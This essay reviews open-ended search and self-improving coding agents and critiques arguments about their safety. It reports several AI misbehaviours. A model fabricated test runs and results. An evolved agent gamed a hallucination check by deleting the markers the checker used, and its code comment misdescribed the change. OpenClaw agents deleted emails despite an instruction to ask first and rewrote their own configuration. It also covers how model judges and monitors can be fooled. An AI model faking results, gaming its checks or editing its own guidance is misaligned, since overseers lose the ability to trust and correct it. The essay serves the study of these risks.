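Some human attempts to steer evolution have succeeded, and others have done harm. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the intended problem. One difference is that the fox breeders examined each generation and chose which animals would reproduce, while the people who released the toads intervened once and had little control afterwards. If the same is true of software, designers will find it easier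 to steer an open-ended search when they can select among its products as it runs, which requires recognising the ones they want.

Nobody knows how often such searches surprise their designers. Lehman et al. (2020) collected first-hand accounts from digital evolution researchers and concluded that surprises are frequent. They add that researchers often treat surprises as obstacles to get past and never report them, so the rate cannot be estimated from these accounts.

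### Is there a fixed objective?

Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search has "no explicit objective" and, elsewhere in the same paper, that finding novel behaviour is the objective. The worked example above shows how both can be true. The designer fixed the formula for $\rho$, the value of $k$ and the way of measuring distance in advance, and the search maximises the resulting score as any other search would. But the score also depends on the archive, which grows, so stopping at (5, 3) was worth 20.3 the first time and 11.7 the second. Under a fitness function, it would be worth the same in every generation. The intrinsic rewards for prediction errors and learning progress change in a similar way, because the agent's model keeps learning.

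A novelty-seeking system has an objective written in its code, but the code doesn't list the behaviours that will score well, because that depends on everything the system has done before. A designer can't rule out a behaviour just by giving it a low score, as they could with a fitness function. They have to change what the system records, the distance measure or the environment, or add a separate constraint.

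Ecoffet and colleagues propose several experiments to test whether adjustments of this kind allow reliable control. In one, researchers would let an open-ended search run for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. In another, they would give MAP-Elites lists of wanted and unwanted cells, then try to find incentives that fill the wanted cells with good solutions without the search ever finding a good solution for an unwanted one.

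## What do foundation models add to open-ended search?

Novelty search, MAP-Elites and POET make new candidates by changing old ones at random and judge the results by a formula a designer wrote beforehand. Random changes work well enough when a candidate is a list of numbers, such as the weights of a small network that steers a robot. They rarely work on computer programs, because most random changes to a program stop it from running. The formula is also a problem, because nobody has managed to write one that measures what people find interesting.

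Foundation models can help with both problems. A model trained on a great deal of human code and text can propose sensible changes and estimate whether people would find a result worth keeping. Some systems use a model for both jobs, and others only for proposing changes.

### Proposing changes

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that, before language models, a self-modifying program had to search through a vast number of possible changes to low-level code or network weights. A language model narrows the search to changes that a programmer might try.

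FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a model only in this way. One of its test problems was bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a box immediately, using as few boxes as possible. The researchers wrote all of the program except the function that decides which box best suits the next item. FunSearch then repeatedly showed a language model a few earlier versions of this function, prompted it for a better one, ran the new version on sample problems, and stored it with its score if it worked. After about one million iterations, FunSearch had a rule that used fewer boxes than the standard rules.

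The method could work even when most of the model's ideas were wrong, because ordinary code counted the boxes and discarded the bad ideas using little compute. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the method from single functions to whole programs. It still needs an automatic score, so it suits problems where a computer can check the answer.

Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, has no such score for its overall progress. The language model GPT-4 proposes each task based on what the agent is carrying and what it has already done. GPT-4 then writes a short program for the task and revises it in response to error messages. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager stores the program in a skill library with a written description. When a later task resembles an earlier one, the agent looks up the stored program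 and builds on it. For example, a program for making a pickaxe can call an older one for collecting wood. The library serves as an archive, and the agent becomes more capable without any change to GPT-4.

### Judging what is interesting

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could already invent and modify its own rules of thumb. But it relied heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. Ren and colleagues cite a 1987 critique by Jürgen Schmidhuber for this point and add that self-improving agents still have trouble judging their own results.

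A model of interestingness is an attempt to automate that user. The best-known example is OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune. It starts from rewards for learning progress, which even without noise can keep an agent busy with trivial variations on a task. Suppose an agent in a game has learned to collect one piece of wood. It can then make progress on collecting two pieces, then three, and could continue like this indefinitely. OMNI therefore gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and uses the model to pick which of the remaining tasks a person would find interestingly different. The agent practises tasks that it is making progress on and that the model rates as interesting. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also has a model write the code for new environments, so the tasks no longer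 have to be listed in advance.

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the language model stands in for the human observer. How well it does so has to be tested. A search guided by the model could keep producing things the model rates as interesting long after people stop finding them interesting.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The most closely studied system of this kind is named after the theoretical machine in *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software. Even a simple change, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may help or hinder the agent depending on the model and the task.

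Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system changes an agent's code, tests the new agent on programming problems, and keeps it if it still works. It starts with one simple agent, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and creating or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats four steps.

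**Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with probabilities that depend on its test score $\alpha_i$ and on $n_i$, the number of its children that can still edit code:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few working children. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

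| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 11% |

B is the most likely parent, although A has the best score. Even C has a reasonable chance of being chosen, so the search can return to a weak agent that might lead to better ones.

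**Changing the code.** OpenAI's model o1 reads the log of a problem that the parent agent failed, the parent's code and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code.

**Testing.** The new agent attempts 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt 200 problems in total.

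The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. It excludes the rest because they could neither solve problems nor modify themselves.

The paper calls the second factor in the formula a novelty bonus, but the factor depends only on how many children an agent has. It does not measure how different the agent's behaviour is, as novelty search would, and the system does not use a model of interestingness to choose what to keep. Foundation models propose every change, and most of the evaluation comes from a benchmark.

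### What the search found

After 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed:

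| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change harmed every later agent, and the Polyglot score did not rise. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed that agent.

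The improvements would look familiar to a programmer. One agent replaced the crude editing tool with a tool that changes a single passage of a file. Later agents made several attempts at each problem and asked a model to pick the best.

Some of the gain may come from spending more. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about \$22,000, whereas a run without the archive, or with the first agent making every change, cost about \$10,000. Each version produced the same number of agents, but the better agents used the model more on each problem. Nobody has reported how the weaker versions would perform with the full run's budget.

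The best agent's score is also likely to be slightly too high when measured on the problems used to select it. It solved 38.0 per cent of that smaller set but 30.7 per cent of the whole of Polyglot, where the first agent solved 14.2 per cent. That is still a large gain, and three separate runs on the smaller set gave similar results.

The improvements carried over to other models much better on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent from the SWE-bench search, it solved 59.5 per cent of 200 problems, compared with 19.0 per cent in the original agent. The agent from the Polyglot search helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. That search had tested its agents with OpenAI's smaller model o3-mini, and many of its changes may have made up for weaknesses specific to that model.

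The agents could rewrite their tools and their way of working, but not the model's weights, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the tests that defined success. Zhang and colleagues kept the outer search fixed because evolving it too would have taken far more computation.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues confined the agents to sandboxes (isolated environments with no general access to the rest of the machine), set time limits, and recorded every change. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a smaller experiment, one agent got a perfect score without doing what the researchers wanted.

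The researchers had noticed that when its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote as if it had used its tools when it had not. In one example, it ran no tests but wrote out a command to run them, output showing that all six had passed, and an explanation of what each had verified. The researchers asked whether the search could evolve agents that don't do this.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, it was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2, with higher scores for fewer imitations and more real tool use. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking program from them.

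One agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, including a way to recognise invented tool results. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes, because it had stopped logging the markers that the checking program looked for. The model could no longer copy the markers, so the program found no imitations, but the underlying problem of invented tool results remained.

A comment in the altered code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. Nothing in it shows an intention to cheat, and someone skimming the changes could easily have taken this one for tidying up. Intent makes no difference to selection, because the search favors whichever agent scores highest. The researchers had hidden the checking program, but agents could still edit the code that produced its evidence. Gaming was more frequent when agents could also see the checking program, so hiding it helped but did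 not prevent the problem.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming problems will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak link. In the two earlier systems they examined, the scores that guided the search correlated at between 0.27 and 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants eventually did.

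Their own system judges an agent by its whole family. It adds up the problems that the agent and all its descendants have passed and failed, and estimates the agent's promise as

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in the family of } a}{\text{passes in the family of } a + \text{failures in the family of } a}$$

where CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, a clade being an ancestor with all its descendants. Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 problems, and its two children passed 10 and 8 of 60. Its family passed 48 of 180, or 27 per cent. Agent B passed only 20 of 60, but its children passed 32 and 35, so its family passed 87 of 180, or 48 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would prefer A as a parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would prefer B.

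The system draws a random number for each agent from a range centred roughly on the agent's estimate, then chooses the agent with the highest number. The range narrows as test results accumulate, so a little-tested family can still be chosen over one with a higher estimate. The system also tests agents one problem at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

The family estimate correlated with later success on the two benchmarks, at 0.63 and 0.78. The best agent solved 34 of 60 problems (56.67 per cent) on SWE-bench Verified, while the two earlier methods solved 30 (50 per cent) and 32 (53.33 per cent). A lead of two problems on a set that small could be luck. The correlations are stronger evidence for the method, and so is the finding that the search needed less than half the computing time.

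Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true value of CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's proof-based machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters. In practice, the system estimates CMP from past descendants, which may be a poor guide to future ones.

The weak correlation matters more for safety than the new record. If an agent's test score is a poor predictor of its descendants' performance, a safety test of the same agent may also be a poor predictor of their safety. This is an inference, because the experiment measured only programming ability.

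### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine works on code partly because improving a coding agent is itself a coding task. Getting better at writing poems would not make an agent better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this dependence by putting two agents into one program. A task agent solves problems, and a meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

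They tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers, and on writing reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. The figures are medians over five runs on tasks that the search had not used:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
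| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, so the system roughly matched what human engineers could do by customising the older one. The gain on paper decisions is also smaller than it looks, since the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A fairer starting point would be about 50 per cent, as an agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers scored 49 per cent in one evaluation.

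Without being told how to improve, the meta agents added code to track scores over many generations and a memory of what had worked. The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the evolved meta agent held fixed, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.630 in 50 iterations, while the original meta agent achieved a median of 0.0. Transferring only the meta agent worked almost as well as transferring the whole program, so most of the benefit came from the improvement procedure. Here too, the starting agent failed because of its output format, and fixing that may account for much of the gap. When both kinds of agent could keep modifying their meta agents for 200 iterations, the evolved ones finished at 0.640 and the fresh ones at 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The evidence therefore supports a faster start on a new task,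 but not sustained acceleration.

In a further trial, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They began with random choice, and in every run they soon wrote versions of a standard formula that favours good but little-explored options. Their average test score was 0.491, against 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule designed by people, though none of these differences was significant. Even in this trial, the agents could not alter the tests.

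Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of tasks may be why, and they do not claim unlimited or accelerating improvement. As with AdA, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether an observer would still have found the agents novel.

Other systems keep the coding agent fixed and change the search around it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes one, Dream-RSI, which uses records of past discoveries to simulate new searches and improves its exploration strategy in those simulations. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) adds another system to the family of Gödel machines.

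### Why control gets harder

A robot in a maze experiment can do little worse than stop in the wrong place, and the experiment's designer can list all its possible actions in advance. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can run any command that its sandbox allows. Outside a sandbox, it could use the same ability to delete files, send messages or install software. Nobody can list in advance everything that an agent could do if it runs arbitrary commands and writes new tools for itself.

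A foundation model's knowledge also widens the range of what a search can produce. Evolving maze robots would never produce malware, because nothing in their world refers to computers. A foundation model has learned from text about computer security, chemistry and persuasion, so a search that keeps asking it for more unusual ideas may need only a few steps to reach a dangerous one. Rainbow Teaming uses this kind of search deliberately to find many different prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. A sandbox offers less protection when the dangerous product is information, since someone can read it and use it elsewhere. We can learn little from the experiments with self-modifying agents about how likely a search is to produce something dangerous, because they all set narrow tasks such as programming or grading.

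Using models as judges creates a different problem. Suppose 20 proposed changes each contain a hidden flaw. A judge that misses one flaw in ten would let 2 through. But if the judge is a copy of the model that proposed the changes, it may miss the same mistakes that model did. If it missed six flaws in ten, 12 would get through. Repeated selection makes this worse, because agents with changes that exploit the judge's mistakes score higher and become the parents of later agents.

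The invented test results show how this could happen. A second copy of the model that read only the transcript would see a command, six passed tests and a sensible summary. Zhang and colleagues caught the fake results using markers that ordinary code had inserted, so detection did not depend on a model finding the text suspicious. A judge from another developer might also help, but only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may make many of the same ones.

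People can still review these systems at their present speed. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, and a determined person could read every change. Nobody could read the million iterations of FunSearch, but its functions could only choose which box to put an item in. Review would be difficult if a search ran as fast as FunSearch and produced agents as free to act as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The *Hyperagents* paper warns that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

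### Where foundation models help

Foundation models also make some things easier to control. When a language model changes a program, a programmer can read the new code, often along with a written reason for the change, whereas novelty search on a neural network produces a new set of numbers that explains very little.

The hyperagents left particularly clear notes. After one change, an agent accepted 94 per cent of research papers and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent. The agent wrote that words such as "fair" and "recognize" in the instructions had made it too lenient, and it set out stricter criteria for the next version. A researcher who reads such a note can see what the agent is trying to fix and check whether its explanation is correct.

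However, written reasons are weaker evidence than the code. A model can write a false account of what it has done, as it did with the six tests, but the code determines what the program will do next. In the case of the missing markers, the comment described a change of format, but the code showed that the markers were gone. The researchers also used the archive to trace the perfect score to the exact change that produced it.

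Foundation models also let designers express wishes that they cannot turn into a formula. A designer who wants MAP-Elites to avoid dangerous solutions has to define them by measurements on a grid. A language model can apply an instruction such as "reject anything that could injure someone" to a solution that nobody foresaw. Zhang and colleagues propose also selecting agents for safety and transparency, and suggest that a part of the system that agents cannot modify might evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.

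Their attempt to evolve more honest tool use was a small test of that idea, and the result was mixed. The search found a partial solution and a fake one, and gave the fake one the higher score. A learned sense of what people value can help filter out obviously bad proposals, but it becomes less reliable once a search is optimising against it. It also inherits people's faults. For example, the hyperagents that predicted paper decisions learned to match those of human reviewers, including any prejudices behind them.

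A judge that agents cannot edit is therefore a sensible precaution, provided they also cannot edit the code that records its evidence. But a fixed judge also limits how the search can develop. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that keeping selection and evaluation fixed makes its experiments safer and more stable, and names letting agents change them as a promising next step.

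## Does endless novelty make a system unsafe?

A self-modifying coding agent can be dangerous for particular reasons, such as having permission to run any command. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that open-endedness itself is a source of danger. An open-ended system keeps producing artifacts that are harder to predict, and people can't reliably judge the safety of something they can't predict. Their judgement that a system is safe may therefore not cover what it produces later.

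If endless novelty makes every open-ended system unsafe, then no test before release can be enough, but if it does so only under extra conditions, developers may be able to prevent those conditions.

### From novelty to failed safety checks

Let $h(A_T)$ be the harm that artifact $A_T$ does, and let $M_t$ be what an observer has learned from the first $t$ artifacts. Sheth and colleagues define the observer's estimate of the risk as

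$$R_t(A_T) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_T)\mid M_t]$$

and count an artifact as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a tolerance $\epsilon$. In their account, safety certification fails when

$$\exists\, t<T<T':\quad R_t(A_T)\le\epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{T'})>\epsilon$$

That is, the observer expects one future artifact to be safe and a later one not to be.

Both estimates come from the same observer at the same time, which causes a problem. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, and after ten artifacts the observer estimates a risk of 0.01 for artifact 11 and 0.2 for artifact 30. The condition holds, but the observer has already predicted the danger and can refuse to approve artifact 30. Now suppose the observer estimates 0.01 for every future artifact, although artifact 30 will in fact do harm of 0.2 on average. A safety argument should address this second case, but the condition does not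 hold in it.

A better version compares the estimate with the harm the system really does. If $\mathbb{E}_S$ is the average over the system's actual behaviour, certification fails when

$$\exists\, t<T:\quad R_t(A_T)\le\epsilon<\mathbb{E}_S[h(A_T)]$$

Their separate condition for failed alignment has the same flaw, and the same change repairs it.

Another step in the argument goes from loss to probability. Under log loss, a common measure, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. For any single artifact, a lower probability therefore means a higher loss. Sheth and colleagues infer that if the average loss rises, the average probability must fall. This is not true in general:

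| Artifact | Probability the observer gave it | Average probability | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.5 every time | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Later | 0.9 in 60% of cases, 0.01 in 40% | 0.54 | 1.9 |

The later artifact has both a higher loss and a higher average probability, because a confident mistake adds a great deal to the log loss. The argument does not need this step, since the novelty condition is already about loss. But anyone who measured predictability by average probability would think this observer had improved, when it had started making confident mistakes.

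### Novelty without harm

Even with these repairs, novelty does not imply harm. For example, a program might prove theorems about knots and write them to a file, with each theorem building on earlier ones. A mathematician who kept reading the theorems would get better at predicting the next one, while a mathematician who stopped would find later ones harder and harder to predict. The program would be open-ended for mathematicians, but $h$ would be zero for every theorem, so they could predict that the next theorem would be harmless even though they couldn't predict the theorem itself.

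Sheth and colleagues concede that a failure of alignment cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires some notion of human values.

The knot program is safe because its unpredictable features do not affect whether it causes harm. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly suggest that open-ended searches may have higher-level regularities that people can predict and use, even if they cannot predict the details. Conversely, an observer who scores only programming ability may predict an agent's next version very well but miss that it now deletes files. A low loss is evidence of safety only if the observer's loss covers the harmful features.

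The argument therefore needs at least two more premises. Harmful artifacts must be within the system's reach, and the observer must be unable to recognise them before they do damage. Both are plausible for an agent that runs on a language model and acts on real accounts, the kind of system that most concerns Sheth and colleagues. But in that case much of the danger comes from what the agent can reach, and a developer can sometimes restrict that without making the agent's artifacts less novel.

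### Seven risks and their assumptions

Sheth and colleagues list seven risks. Only the one about unpredictability follows from the definition, and only in part.

| Risk | Follows from the definition? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can't anticipate harm because the system is unpredictable | In part: later artifacts get harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning | The unpredictable features affect harm |
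| 2. Designers give up control in exchange for creativity | No | The search has no fixed goal, or old guidance stops working as the system changes |
| 3. Alignment has to hold for values that can change | No | A standard of human values, and something that moves the system away from it |
| 4. People can't reproduce or explain particular results | No | Small differences grow, or records are incomplete |
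| 5. The search wastes computing and labour | No | Long or expensive runs with uncertain returns |
| 6. Society can't keep up, people lose influence, and nobody is clearly responsible | No | Artifacts that spread quickly and affect many people |
| 7. Speed, novelty and safety conflict | No | A shared limit, such as reviewers' time |

Many of the agents that companies want to build would meet several of these extra requirements. But which ones they meet varies from system to system, so a developer has to check each requirement individually.

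On the loss of control, Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with systems that have a fixed objective. But Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, and its objective was always to win at Go. A system can have a fixed objective and still keep surprising people, at least where success is as easy to define as in a board game.

Traceability also depends on how people build the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive made tracing fairly easy, but tracing would be harder for an agent that learns from live websites and conversations, because nobody could recreate everything it had seen.

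Sheth and colleagues warn of a social risk that artifacts may arrive faster than society can interpret them. But under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer learn from it, even if it keeps running. A safety rule limited to systems that are open-ended for humans would therefore stop applying just as people lost the ability to understand the system.

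Sheth and colleagues also cite reported incidents with OpenClaw agents as early signs of these risks. One agent had access to a user's email and an instruction to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed it and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

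Deleting emails is not novel, and an agent with one fixed task could lose an instruction in the same way. The configuration file is a better example because the agent changed the text that was supposed to guide it. In both cases, fairly ordinary precautions would probably have helped, without anyone having to predict what the agent would do next. The developer could have stored the instruction where compression could not remove it, and set an alert for changes to the file.

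### How long does a safety check last?

A developer can also repeat the safety check as the system changes. Whether this works depends on how quickly old checks go out of date, which the following invented systems illustrate. Suppose that an observer's safety judgements are reliable as long as the prediction loss is no higher than some tolerance. (For a real system, someone would have to establish this first.)

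In a steady system, the loss on artifact $T$ after seeing $t$ artifacts is $T-t$, and the tolerance is 3. The next three artifacts always have losses of 1, 2 and 3, so each check covers three more artifacts, and a developer who repeats it after every third artifact is always covered.

In an accelerating system, the loss is $T^2-t^2$ and the tolerance is 9:

| Check made after artifact | Loss on the next artifact | Loss two ahead | Loss three ahead | Artifacts covered |
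|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 20 | 33 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 24 | 39 | 0 |

From artifact 5 onwards, even checking after every artifact is not enough, because the loss on the next artifact is $2t+1$, which grows without limit. If the developer raised the tolerance to 99, the checks would stop being enough after artifact 49 instead.

Both systems are open-ended, because the loss rises with $T$ and falls with $t$. So is the earlier example with a loss of $1-1/(1+T-t)$, which never reaches 1. With a tolerance of 1, that system would need only one check. A developer therefore can't determine from open-endedness alone how often to check a system, or whether any schedule of checks would be enough. To find out, the developer would have to measure how fast the loss on the next artifact grows for an observer who keeps learning.

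These examples are about forecasting artifacts that don't exist yet. A developer can also hold each artifact in a sandbox and examine it before it has any effect, just as the mathematician can read a theorem he couldn't predict. Inspection could keep even the accelerating system safe if people understood what they were inspecting. It helps less when the artifact is an action with immediate effects, such as sending an email. It also helps less when the artifact is a new agent, because the inspector still has to forecast how that agent will behave in untested situations.

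Repeated checks also give repeated chances to make a mistake. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1 per cent of unsafe changes, and its mistakes are independent. After 100 unsafe changes, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has let at least one through. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies what happens when the changes go on forever. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the check accepts the $n$-th change if it is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. The paper sets two requirements:

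$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n \text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The requirement on $\delta_n$ leaves a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change, but the check must keep getting stricter to meet it. The requirement on $\text{TPR}_n$ lets the system keep improving indefinitely. The paper proves that a check that classifies changes as safe or unsafe cannot meet both requirements if $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ for any $p > 1$. The proof does not cover some slower schedules, but over any practical period such a check would still accept far fewer improvements than one that verified each change. A developer who plans to rely on endless checks therefore has to consider what kind of check to use, as well as how often to run it.

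### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues draw speed, novelty and safety as the corners of an "impossible triangle". Speed is how quickly new artifacts appear, and novelty is how original they are. They write that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third", and that this is structural rather than accidental. They do not prove this claim or propose units for measuring the three.

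In the caption to their diagram, they make the weaker claim that nobody can maximise all three at once. This is much easier to believe, because most real systems are not at the maximum of any of the three. A programmer who fixes a bug that made a search repeat itself may get faster and more varied results without making the system less safe. Someone could also run the knot program on a faster computer and extend it to other harmless branches of mathematics.

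FunSearch combined speed and novelty with little danger, because its functions could only choose a box. Sheth and colleagues could fairly reply that its designers achieved this safety by confining novelty to one small function, but that reply supports only the weaker claim.

A trade-off does appear when reviewers have limited time. Suppose they work eight hours a day and need an hour for each artifact. They can examine everything a system makes if it makes eight artifacts a day, but only half if it makes sixteen. If the artifacts are also less familiar and take two hours each, they can examine only a quarter. However, the developer can hire more reviewers or give them better tools, so the triangle seems to reflect limited resources more than a fixed law.

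As evidence, Sheth and colleagues point to ClawHub, the community registry of add-ons for OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw had reportedly passed 300,000 users, and the registry had grown to more than 5,400 add-ons. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures show poor security in a fast-growing project, but they don't measure novelty or compare the registry with a slower-growing one.

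*SEABench* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a tension between capability and safety. In the test cases where only one version of an agent failed on safety, the self-evolved version failed in 514 and the original in 242. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that choosing updates for their usefulness can let unsafe ones in if the choice leaves out relevant constraints, but that this does not mean usefulness and safety must always conflict.

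*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) does prove a different trade-off. In the fully general case, no program that always reaches a decision on proposed changes to an agent can both reject every change that fails to improve the agent and accept every change that does. A developer willing to miss some improvements can still avoid bad changes, if only by rejecting everything. Exhaustive checking also works when the tests are bounded and the number of proposed changes is finite and known. But the guarantee then covers only the test score, and a series of accepted changes can raise that score while the agent's true performance falls.

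### The Moltbook trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a claim that sounds more decisive. (They are a different team from the one that built the Huxley-Gödel Machine.) They argue that a society of AI agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input, and safety that never declines. Their mathematical model has four parts:

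1. An ideal distribution $\pi^*$ gives every possible output the probability it ought to have by human safety standards. Nearly all of this probability falls on a set $\mathcal{S}$ of safe outputs.
2. In each round, the agents together produce $N$ pieces of text. They may filter these by their own criteria.
3. Each agent then retrains so that text of this kind becomes more probable.
4. The agents are isolated, so once their current state $\Theta_t$ is known, $\pi^*$ has no further influence on their next state $\Theta_{t+1}$.

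If $P_t$ is the distribution that the agents learn from in round $t$, the distance from ideal safety is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t)=\sum_z \pi^*(z)\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

where $z$ runs over all possible outputs. This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. It becomes large when $P_t$ gives very little probability to something that $\pi^*$ treats as common.

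Part of the proof concerns information. A photocopy of a photocopy can't show more of the original than the first photocopy did. Likewise, the agents can't gain information about human standards if none comes in:

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Wang and colleagues conclude that information about safety "inevitably decays", but the inequality shows only that it cannot increase. Agents that kept an exact copy of their original safety rules would lose none of it. Having this information also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent that broke every rule on purpose would have to know all the rules.

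The other part of the proof explains how a loss could happen. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 texts per round, and one kind of safe response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that it does not appear in a given round is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither this response nor anything similar appears, retraining shrinks its probability by some fraction $\eta$, apart from a small remainder. If $\eta$ were 0.1 and the remainder zero, ten such rounds would cut the probability from 0.001 to about 0.00035, making the response even more likely to be absent from the next round.

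This is a plausible account of how a model could forget behaviour it rarely practises, but the shrinking is an assumption, and the theorem applies only once some kinds of safe behaviour have already become rare. Wang and colleagues do not prove that every isolated system reaches that stage, and they write in their corollary that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety. Their model also lets agents filter their own training text, so agents that began with a good safety filter might keep rare safe responses in that text as long as the filter stayed intact.

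The distance can also grow without anyone being worse off. Suppose $\pi^*$ gives equal probability to two polite ways of refusing a dangerous request, and the agents come to use only one of them. Every answer is still safe, but the divergence is infinite because the other refusal now has probability zero. Wang and colleagues count both this narrowing and a real shift towards harmful outputs as losses of safety.

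They also compare the decline of safety to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder increases in a closed system. The comparison is loose because some of the failures they describe, such as agents repeating one stock reply, involve too much order, and one of their remedies is to make the agents' output more random.

### What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of self-evolving system built on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. In one, a questioner agent wrote problems for a solver agent, and both learned from the results by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents talked to one another and stored summaries in memory. Each system ran for 20 rounds.

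After every round, the researchers sent the agents 50 harmful requests, using an automated method to get past their safeguards. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The agents also did worse on 817 questions that test for common falsehoods. The memory system's resistance to attack declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

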